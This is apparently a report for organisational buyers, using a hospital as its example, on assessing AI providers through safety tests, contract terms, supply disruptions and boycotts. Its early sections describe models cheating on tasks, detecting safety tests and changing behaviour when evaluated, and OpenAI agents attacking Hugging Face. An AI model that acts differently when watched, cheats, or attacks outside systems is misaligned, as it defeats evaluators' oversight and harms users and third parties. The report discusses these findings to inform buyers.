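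The tracker, which news reports call independent, has a connection to OpenAI, the company at the top of the table. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, co-founded Gray Swan. Gray Swan also sells AI security products and has a model in the tracker under its own Cygnet name. None of this shows that the results are wrong, and Gray Swan publishes an independence policy. But because the questions are private, outsiders can't easily repeat the tests, so a buyer who relies on the tracker has reason to try a few similar tasks of its own.

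### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, but that assumption is becoming weaker. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats models' awareness of being tested as a limit on fixed tests. OpenAI combines these tests with monitoring and with audits that search for misbehaviour. The news summary *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has warned policymakers that the monitoring of models is advancing too slowly compared with the models.

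The problem extends beyond one company. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line announcing a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative because the experiment was small, took a couple of days, and the charted results cover one environment. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability to recognise tests in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

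Safety tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use.

What the models infer about the purpose of the test may explain this. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured raised the results a great deal if the description was correct and lowered them a great deal if it was false. A model that treats a safety test as a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would normally obey. So a buyer can't correct for evaluation awareness by marking every score down.

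Buyers can make their tests harder for a model to recognise by using real documents with the names removed instead of invented ones. The tools should return realistic data, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. The hospital could also run part of the test with and without a line saying it is a test, as peralice did. If the results differ, the scores are unreliable. If they match, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests, so the hospital should keep checking a sample of real letters once the assistant is in use.

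### What a good result says about the company

Buyers can't practically test for rare catastrophic failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, they would need about three million trials without one, and they would first have to think of the situation that triggers it.

Customers also cannot test what happens inside a developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that even specialists who examine a finished model before release could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It argues that many risks depend as much on the developer's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use, as on the model. Apollo has been moving into this kind of work inside developers, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging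 Face case supports it. OpenAI's newest models cheat less than almost any others on Gray Swan's tests, yet a few months earlier OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face.

A good result is therefore strong evidence about one version of a product in one setting, and modest evidence that the developer worked on the behaviour tested. It gives the hospital most of what it needs to judge the risk of wrong doses and leaked records, but it reveals little about how the developer protects its models from theft or whether anyone there can stop a launch.

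A buyer can learn more about the company by reporting a bad result. The hospital can send the provider a reproducible failure, note how long the reply takes and whether it explains the cause, and rerun the case after the next two updates. If the model then passes the exact example but fails a slightly reworded one, the provider has probably patched the test case without fixing the underlying fault.

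## Contract terms, monitoring and the ability to leave

If a contract requires the provider to fix reported faults within 30 days, a hospital can insist on it. Without such a term, the fix may be voluntary. A provider can change a promise on its website at any time, but it can change a signed contract only in the ways the contract allows. Standard terms often allow many changes, so it is sensible to read the amendments clause first.

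### Training, retention and human review

When a provider promises not to train its models on customers' data, a buyer also needs to know how long the provider keeps the data and who can read it. A company could keep that promise while storing all of a hospital's letters for a month and letting staff read any that its filters flag.

The answers differ more between a company's consumer and business products than between one company and another. In autumn 2025, four large providers published these standard terms:

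| Company | Training on consumer chats | How long it keeps consumer chats | Training on business customers' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Not by default |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise a 30-day period | Not by default |
| Google | Yes, unless the user changes a setting | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Not without permission |
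| Microsoft | Yes in most countries, unless the user opts out | 18 months by default | Not for its main models |

A doctor who pastes notes into a personal account gets much weaker terms than the hospital has for the same model. In the United States, a hospital also needs a HIPAA agreement with any company that handles patients' data for it, and consumer accounts don't come with one. A five-person clinic has no power to negotiate, but it can get most of this protection by paying for a business plan.

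Providers can change these terms for existing users. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default. It then asked existing users to choose whether to allow training, with the permission switch already turned on. Buyers should save a dated copy of the terms they accept and compare it with the current version at each review.

Retention promises also have exceptions. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero-retention agreements. Zero retention protects a hospital better than a promise to delete, because the provider has no stored data to hand over. However, it isn't available for some models, such as Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock, which has a 30-day retention rule.

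Buyers can also ask whether pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button gives the provider permission to keep a conversation and learn from it. A hospital may want to switch those buttons off.

### Terms on changes, incidents, audits and money

Most of the other important terms come in a weak and a strong form:

| Subject | A weak term | A stronger term |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | The provider may update the service at any time | The provider gives 60 days' notice before it replaces or retires the version named in the contract, and lets the customer test the new one beside it |
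| Incidents | The provider reports breaches of personal data without undue delay | It reports within 72 hours anything that affects the customer's data or the model the customer uses, and explains the cause later |
| Audits | The provider supplies certificates on request | It supplies full audit reports every year, answers written questions, and accepts an inspection after a serious incident |
| Indemnity | The provider covers copyright claims, if the customer left the filters on | It also covers claims that result from its own data breaches |
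| Liability | One cap, equal to 12 months' fees, applies to everything | A separate and higher cap applies to data breaches |
| Safety conduct | The contract is silent | The provider follows its published safety framework, reports any weakening of it, and lets the customer leave with a refund |

The liability cap limits the value of the other promises. In 2025, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms capped most claims at about a year's fees. Suppose a hospital pays $60,000 a year and a breach exposes 20,000 patients' records. Notifying the patients and answering their questions at $10 each would cost $200,000, but under such a cap the hospital could recover at most about $60,000. An indemnity may fall outside the cap, so a buyer needs to read both clauses together.

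The weak incident term covers only personal data. It would not have required OpenAI to tell customers that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, unless the agents had also taken those customers' data. A buyer that cares about a provider's effect on the world has to ask for a wider clause.

Few contracts include a clause on the provider's safety conduct. Such a clause lets the customer bring its own claim if the provider breaches it, whereas only the state can enforce California's SB 53. The customer might struggle to prove financial loss, so a right to leave early with a refund is more useful than a right to damages.

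Larger buyers can get more of this. In negotiations with the Pentagon, which had an agreement with it worth up to $200 million, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but refused to drop two. Few customers could get a developer to rewrite its usage policy. A large hospital group can realistically negotiate notice periods, a higher liability cap for data breaches, audit reports and renewal prices. Small hospitals can sometimes join a purchasing consortium that negotiates for all its members. Otherwise, they can choose the right plan, turn off settings they dislike and sign for one year instead of three.

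Regulation gives some buyers more leverage. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to secure inspection rights and exit plans when a technology supplier supports a critical function. A bank can therefore tell the supplier that the law doesn't allow banks to sign without them.

In the opinion article *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026), a consultant to small and medium-sized companies, recommends that buyers get price caps, export formats and exit terms in writing before they sign, because "after you sign, you are asking your vendor for a favor".

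### The same model under two contracts

A hospital can buy access to Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock. If it uses Bedrock, its main contract is with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which handles billing, storage and security notices. Anthropic still sets the usage policy and promises to cover copyright claims over Claude's output.

The notice period for the same model can differ depending on whether a customer buys directly from the developer or through a cloud host. In 2025 Anthropic promised its direct customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a public model, while AWS promised at least six months for models on Bedrock. A hospital that needs four months to test a replacement would have been safer on Bedrock. However, using Fable 5 through Bedrock no longer keeps the hospital's data from Anthropic.

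The version of a model that a buyer gets can also depend on who they are. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a 2025 case in which the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had a separate, less restricted version for national security users, and it worked with outside partners to make Claude usable for the agency's work. A hospital that studies infectious diseases could run into similar refusals, so it should ask which versions and settings are available through the route it buys from.

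An application maker adds a third set of terms. It may promise the hospital 90 days' notice of changes when its own supplier promises only 60. The hospital can ask the application maker to confirm in writing that its contracts with the host and the developer allow it to keep each promise.

### How Anthropic's limits on military use became a supply problem

A provider's ethical position can affect continuity of supply, though buyers tend to treat the two separately. It did so for some of Anthropic's customers in 2026. After the company refused to allow its products to be used for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using them. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

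The effects reached customers that had nothing to do with weapons. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access within days. According to the California court's order, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them.

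The legal basis was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. On 3 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws:

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Purchases for the military's national security systems | Potentially the whole government, but in this case only Pentagon contracts |
| Which risk it addresses | An adversary sabotaging or subverting a system | Anyone sabotaging or otherwise manipulating a product |
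| What the court decided | A judge in California set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | An appeals court in Washington upheld it by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Not in force | In force |

The two courts disagreed about how much power Anthropic has over its models. In California, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. She ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and called the measures "illegal and baseless". The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

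Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the September ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military can't use an old version forever. The majority considered this power enough to create a risk of manipulation, even if Anthropic meant well. The judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

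Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to stop deliberate and deceptive sabotage and that it did not cover a supplier that openly enforces the limits in its contract. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, makes the same criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns of new uncertainty for any firm that sells to the military. CCIA has an interest in suppliers' freedom to set terms, but its concern follows directly from the ruling, which exposes suppliers with firm ethical limits to a legal risk in defence work that other suppliers don't face.

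On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposes American firms to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Law360). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

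### What defence contractors have to do

The surviving designation restricts contractors' use of Claude in work on Pentagon contracts, but not in work for other customers. The government accepted this limit in court, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's July guide, *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026). Government lawyers had already conceded a similar point about the California case, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). The agency that runs central government purchasing restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, after Judge Lin's first order.

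Suppose a university hospital has a Pentagon contract for research on battlefield injuries. It can keep using Claude for discharge letters, but not to analyse data for that contract. If the contract contains the standard supply-chain clauses, the hospital has to make reasonable inquiries, report any covered use within three business days of finding it, and plan how to deal with it. It may also have to find out whether its software suppliers use Claude, which many hospitals could not do quickly.

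Mayer Brown found that military offices and their main contractors were sending requests that differed in scope, deadline and wording. Some asked only for a ticked box, while others asked a company to audit all its internal systems and suppliers, or to commit to removing Claude by a fixed date. Many of the longer questionnaires mentioned the federal law against false statements, so a careless answer could create legal risk. The firm advises contractors to check which clauses are actually in the contract, certify only what they have verified, and record removal costs in case they can recover them.

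These duties give every buyer a reason to keep a list of where it uses each model, including models inside other companies' software. Even a hospital that does no defence work may need this list after a security breach.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The June suspension gave customers no time to prepare. Fable 5 launched on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that an export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not identify users' nationalities in real time.

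In its letter, the government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that the model had undergone thousands of hours of testing before launch, with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute taking part. A customer could have read all the evidence of careful testing and still lost access to the model within a week.

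Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access returned worldwide on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions only the platforms that Anthropic controls, so a customer of a cloud host would have needed to ask the host when it would restore access.

Fable 5 was slightly different when it came back. According to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026), Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would now pass some routine tasks, such as writing and debugging code, to an older model, Opus 4.8. A software team that had tested Fable 5 in its first week could no longer rely on those results.

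Contracts usually offer buyers little help when a provider stops a service to obey the law, because standard terms excuse the provider. A buyer can still ask for a refund for each day of suspension, whatever the cause, and for the right to leave if the suspension lasts more than 30 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that customers may need a way to check their users' nationality. A hospital with many foreign doctors would find that difficult, but without such a check it could lose a model for all its staff when the law bars only some of them.

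### Chinese open-weight models

A buyer can protect itself from this kind of sudden shutdown by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Many of the best such models are Chinese, which creates a different political risk. Some members of the US Congress consider Chinese AI a security risk and have proposed keeping it out of federal agencies.

Defenders of the models reply that a buyer can run them locally, without sending any data to China. This addresses fears about privacy and sudden withdrawal, but it is less reassuring about faults already inside the model, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain situations, because testing can't rule those out. Running the model locally also doesn't change the legal risk. If Congress passed a ban that also covered contractors, a hospital with federal contracts might have to remove the model from that work wherever it ran.

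A buyer that uses a Chinese model can prepare cheaply by testing one open-weight model from another country on the same cases.

### Rules for public buyers

Public bodies often have less freedom over contract terms than companies do. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. This provision prevents suppliers from adding their own ethical limits, leaving only the law and the military's own rules as restrictions. A developer's published weapons policy may therefore differ from what it has agreed to in a particular military contract.

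In April 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling US civilian agencies to prohibit suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to guard against being locked in to one supplier. In December 2025 it added requirements on political neutrality and told agencies to ask suppliers of language models for their usage policies and system cards or similar documents.

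A group of public purchasing specialists supported by the European Commission published model clauses for AI contracts in March 2025. One version is for high-risk AI systems, and a lighter one is for other systems. Under the clauses, the supplier promises to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight and cooperate with audits. The clauses are voluntary, and they leave price, liability and intellectual property to the rest of the contract.

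Under the Pentagon's rule, the supplier has no control over how the customer uses a model. The European clauses give the customer more control over how the supplier builds and maintains it. A private hospital can copy the European clauses free of charge. Large developers may refuse them for a standard product, but a small application maker that wants the contract has more reason to accept them.

### When to review a provider again

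An annual review would have missed a great deal in 2026. Between February and November, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, lost access to military work, had a model suspended, brought it back in altered form, suffered an intrusion and listed its shares. A full reassessment after each event would exhaust most purchasing departments, so it makes sense to reopen only the part of the assessment that the event affects:

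| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces a model or routes some tasks to another one | The buyer's own test cases |
| The provider changes its rules on training, retention or human review | Privacy terms and settings |
| The developer, host or application maker has a breach or a serious safety incident | Whether it affected the buyer, and how soon the company disclosed it |
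| The developer weakens its safety framework or crosses a threshold | Safeguards, and the reasons for choosing this developer |
| Ownership, board control or military policy changes | The buyer's ethical requirements |
| A government or court restricts the provider | Whether the buyer may continue, and whether its backup works |

To catch these events, a named employee could spend an hour each quarter checking the provider's release notes, security page and policy changes, and the developer's filings if it has listed shares. Monthly checks are more sensible for a tool that affects patients' treatment. The full review is best done about six months before the contract renews, while the buyer still has time to test an alternative and can credibly threaten to leave.

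### Designing for replacement

When a supplier fails, having alternatives matters more than compensation. Sweeney recalls that in 2011 a major database company stopped developing its software for a type of server on which many firms ran their most important systems. Although these customers had contracts, they had no alternative to switch to.

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) use the Pentagon dispute to work out how an organisation can keep its freedom to choose. They list five ways a supplier can constrain a customer, none of which requires bad intentions: it can restrict uses, change the model, withdraw it, or hide how it works, and the customer's staff can gradually adapt their habits to what the model does well.

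The paper proposes that a customer place its own software between its staff and the models. This software chooses which model gets a task, converts the answers into a common format, applies the customer's rules, and records what happened. It also requires a person to approve any important action. The customer can then stay on one version of a model, return to an earlier one, or replace the model without rebuilding everything around it. The paper does not test the design, but a hospital could use the same arrangement for patient letters.

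Replacing a model is still more work than changing a setting. When Uduimoh and colleagues gave six models the same instructions, some became much safer and one barely improved. Instructions that a hospital has refined for one model may work badly with another, so the hospital has to test its backup model with those instructions before it needs to switch.

The best backup depends on what goes wrong:

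| Backup | If the cloud host fails | If a government suspends one model | If a government excludes the whole developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model from a second host | Works | Fails | Fails |
| An older model from the same developer and host | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Another developer's model on the same host | Fails | Works | Works |
| An open-weight model on the buyer's own machines | Works | Works | Works, unless the government bars that model too |

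In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could have switched to an older Claude model. Switching would not have helped a defence contractor that had to remove all Anthropic products from its military work. Using two American developers may not protect a hospital outside the United States, because both are subject to American export controls.

Using a large cloud company as the host doesn't remove these risks. iStart's *AI isn’t ready* reports advice, based on Gartner's research, to rely on the major cloud companies for a large rollout, and describes OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta as "fully innovation ready, but not fully enterprise ready". A large host may well offer better support and firmer contracts than the developer, but it can't supply a model that the developer has had to disable.

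In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI model to help write 2,000 discharge letters a month. Preparing a second provider as a backup takes 150 hours of staff time: 60 for legal and security checks, 40 for rewriting instructions, and 50 for marking 300 test letters at ten minutes each. Checking 30 letters a month then takes another 60 hours a year. Without a backup, if the main model were unavailable for 19 days, doctors would have to write about 1,270 letters without it, which would take about 210 extra hours at ten extra minutes per letter.

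The backup also takes 210 hours of staff time in its first year, so on staff time alone it breaks even only if such an interruption is certain. In later years it saves time on average if the yearly chance of an interruption is above about 28%. For letters that doctors can write themselves, the hospital might do better to test an older model from the same provider, which needs no new contract. For software that flags urgent messages, the hospital would want a second provider ready, or enough nurses to read every message, because missing an emergency can be fatal.

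The buyer should also be able to export its instructions, test cases, logs and corrected letters in a format that another supplier can read. These are often worth more than the remaining months of the contract. A model that a provider has customised with the buyer's data is usually impossible to move, but the buyer can keep the data and reuse it. Switching should become easier for European buyers from 12 January 2027, when the EU's Data Act, as adopted in 2023, bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch. The ban doesn't cover the hospital's own time for testing and retraining, which is the whole cost of switching in the example.

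## Whether customers' choices change what developers do

Some buyers choose a careful provider only to protect themselves, while others also hope that the provider they reject will improve. For that to happen, the rejected developer must lose sales, work out that its conduct was the reason, and decide that changing is cheaper than losing more customers.

A developer that loses a customer doesn't always lose revenue. A hospital that cancels its contract with OpenAI may switch to a letter-writing assistant that runs on an OpenAI model, so OpenAI still receives part of the hospital's money. If computing power is scarce, a developer can sell another customer the capacity the hospital no longer uses. When people delete a free account, the developer loses no subscription fees, though it does lose a possible future subscriber.

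The developer may also misjudge why a customer left. Its records show the departure, but not whether the customer objected to a military contract, found a better model or ran out of budget. A developer that guesses wrong might cut its price, or spend more on performance and less on testing.

Even a developer that understands the complaint will weigh the cost of acting on it. Suppose an extra team of security testers costs $20 million a year, and each business customer brings in $10,000 of annual profit. The team pays for itself if it wins or keeps 2,000 customers. But if only one in ten of the customers who care about such testing can tell whether it takes place, the developer needs 20,000 customers who care to cover the cost, and publishing a reassuring statement would cost far less.

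### What business buyers report

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at US companies for its report *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. As reasons for moving to a new model, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. Respondents could give several reasons. A gap of four points in a survey of this size could easily be due to chance, so the figures show that security and safety mattered about as much as price and performance, not that they mattered more.

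The category "security and safety" is also very broad. A bank that fears a leak of customer records and a charity that worries about biological weapons would both choose it, so the 46% doesn't measure how many buyers care about harm to strangers. Answers also depend heavily on the question. In the same survey, only 1% named price as a concern when selecting AI applications.

Menlo discloses that it has invested in Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-minded company. Gülen (2025) reports that Menlo led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and joined a later one worth $3.5 billion. Menlo therefore has an interest in finding that customers switch providers for safety.

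Performance was more prominent in Menlo's later surveys. In summer 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) asked 150 people who build AI applications what they had done over the past year. Two-thirds had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had not switched at all, and 11% had changed provider. Menlo concluded that performance, not price, drives these decisions. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, which Menlo published that December, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to models and OpenAI 27%. It attributed Anthropic's lead mainly to programming. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't show that interest in safety fell.

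A survey by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, found that OpenAI was ahead of its competitors. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. Of these companies, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, and OpenAI received about 56% of their spending. The sample was not random, and these companies may have been ahead of others in adopting AI.

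Each investor found that the company it had invested in was in the lead, which is a good reason to distrust both rankings. But the two firms agree that Anthropic gained customers because its models improved, and this is more convincing because their financial interests are opposed.

In the Andreessen Horowitz results, some executives gave data security as a reason for preferring closed models, and 65% preferred established suppliers where they had the choice, citing trust, easier purchasing and compatibility with existing systems. In the firm's 2024 survey, control over data ranked above cost among the attractions of open-source models. These answers mostly concern risks to the buyer. Neither firm published how many buyers had considered weapons testing, military sales or who can stop a release.

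Large companies are at least well placed to act on such concerns. Wang and colleagues found that 81% used models from three or more families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. A company that has contracts with three developers can move work from one to another without starting a new purchasing process. It can also explain its reasons to an account manager, which few individual subscribers can do.

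### What individuals say they would pay for

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, tried to put a price on some of these concerns. In June 2026 Zou surveyed 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants. Six times, each participant chose one of two hypothetical subscriptions or neither. The subscriptions differed in monthly price, whether people might review the user's conversations, whether the company might train on them, and whether answers might contain sponsored content.

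A $1 increase in price made participants about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan, and a promise of no human review made them 11.6 points more likely. From such comparisons, Zou estimated the extra monthly price that would cancel out the appeal of each promise:

| Feature of the plan | Estimated value per month | Choices for which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
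| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Price | – | 38% |

Participants valued avoiding human review at $9.45 for tasks they did not consider sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. Price was the most common main reason for participants' choices, but the three promises together accounted for most of them.

The experiment probably makes privacy look more influential than it is in the market. The imaginary plans never differed in quality, so participants never had to choose between privacy and better answers, and they didn't have to pay. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever bought a plan for better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

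Zou measured attitudes to privacy, not to AI safety more widely. Privacy and safety can conflict, as they do over data retention on Amazon Bedrock, and strong demand for privacy could discourage a developer from running checks that protect other people.

Higher trust did not mean wider use either. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher, but Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users and ChatGPT for 58%. People who used Claude trusted it much more than those who had only heard of it, but Zou could not tell whether using it raised their trust or people who already trusted it were more likely to try it. Zou works at Profound, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers.

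Payment records show what people do but not their reasons. Mark Egan of Harvard Business School and three colleagues studied US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to April 2026. According to Lisa's *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (2026), each company kept 20% to 45% of its subscribers for a year, and consumers increasingly treated the services as close substitutes. 凤凰网's *哈佛研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, adds that when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users switching to it or renewing rose by about 25% that month.

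Individual subscribers leave easily, but often for a better model, and they respond strongly to price. The researchers estimated that a provider that raised its price by 10% would lose 46% of its paying users. A developer that added $2 to a $20 subscription to pay for safety work its customers couldn't see might therefore lose nearly half of them. The estimate depends on the researchers' model of demand. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that the data also exclude free users and company accounts.

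Better information might make people more willing to pay. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 610 participants could earn more by letting an AI system use their personal data, at the risk of a leak that would cost them money. When they knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the AI, as many as in a comparison group that faced the same financial risk but no threat to privacy. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak made them less willing to use it. Participants also bid on a label that revealed whether a system was safe, and they offered more than its expected financial value. They paid with money they had earned in the experiment, but the label was perfectly accurate, unlike any real label for AI.

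### The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

The clearest test of customers' power came on the last weekend of February 2026. Anthropic had just lost its military work because it would not drop two limits on Claude's use, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Users urged each other to leave ChatGPT, many through a campaign called QuitGPT.

Press reports quoted several large numbers, which measure very different things:

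| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT, 28 February | Up 295% on the day before | Deletions of the phone app on one day |
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT, 28 February to 3 March | Up 200% on the previous 30 days' average | Deletions per day over four days |
| QuitGPT's total on about 3 March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, shared messages and website registrations |
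| QuitGPT's total about a week after the deal | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges and social media shares |
| QuitGPT's pledges by mid-June | 700,000 | Promises to cancel ChatGPT |

The uninstall figures come from the data firm Sensor Tower. A 295% rise means almost four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday. But *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives only percentages, so the number of people is unknown. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT on its website.

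QuitGPT's own totals don't show how many users left ChatGPT, because they combine people who shared a post with people who stopped paying. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives the earlier total, and FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) gives the later one. Even if all 2.5 million people counted had been users who left for good, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

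The effect on use was visible but much smaller than the rise in uninstalls suggests. Daily users of the app in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday. Some of that drop was probably the usual weekend dip, because daily users were down only 2% from the previous week. Website visits fell more, down 17% on Sunday from a week earlier. Worldwide, the app's daily users rose by 3% on Monday.

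Anthropic benefited immediately. Claude's US downloads roughly doubled in two days, rising by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by about 60%. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's.

The Pentagon dispute doesn't explain all of Claude's rise. Lee's figures show that the app had already climbed about 100 places before the weekend of the boycott, from 124th on 28 January to just outside the top 20 on 22 February. Similarweb, another data firm, cautioned that other factors may have contributed. OpenAI's critics also had mixed motives. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that some cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political fund supporting President Trump.

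OpenAI did change its contract with the military. On 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additional terms that barred intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The military's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a further contract change to use the systems. OpenAI did not cancel the agreement, and outsiders cannot check how the military applies the new terms.

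The timing suggests that public pressure mattered, but customers were not the only source of it. Lawyers had criticised the first version, and so had some of OpenAI's own staff, who are harder to replace than subscribers. OpenAI has not said how many subscribers it lost or how much those losses influenced its decision.

The campaign continued for months and was still active in June, when OpenAI was considering a stock-market listing, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026). Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported the 700,000 pledges that month. If everyone who pledged had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $168 million over a year. The real loss must have been smaller, since not everyone keeps a pledge and most people use ChatGPT for free. Many subscribers would also have left anyway, since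 only about 45% of OpenAI's subscribers were still paying a year after their first payment, according to 凤凰网's figures.

ChatGPT kept growing and reached a billion monthly users in June, according to Makwana (2026) in *Is ChatGPT headed the way of MSN?*. Makwana also refers to a drop in paid subscriptions. The boycott and better models from competitors may both have contributed to that drop, but the published figures can't separate their effects.

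Research on other boycotts suggests that sales effects tend to be short-lived. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2022) examines sales at the food company Goya after its chief executive praised President Trump in 2020. Opponents called for a boycott and supporters bought more. Sales rose by 22% overall, but the increase disappeared within three weeks.

A boycott can still work by damaging a company's reputation. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts that US newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew a lot of press attention and their reputation was already declining. OpenAI's change to its contract fits this pattern better than it fits a response to lost revenue, which the company could hardly have measured in three days.

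### When public pressure works on AI companies

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 disputes in which people demanded changes from those who build or use AI, including lawsuits, protests and complaints to regulators as well as boycotts. The researchers chose well-documented and varied cases, so the share that succeeded is a poor guide to a new campaign's chances, but the cases do show what successful campaigns had in common.

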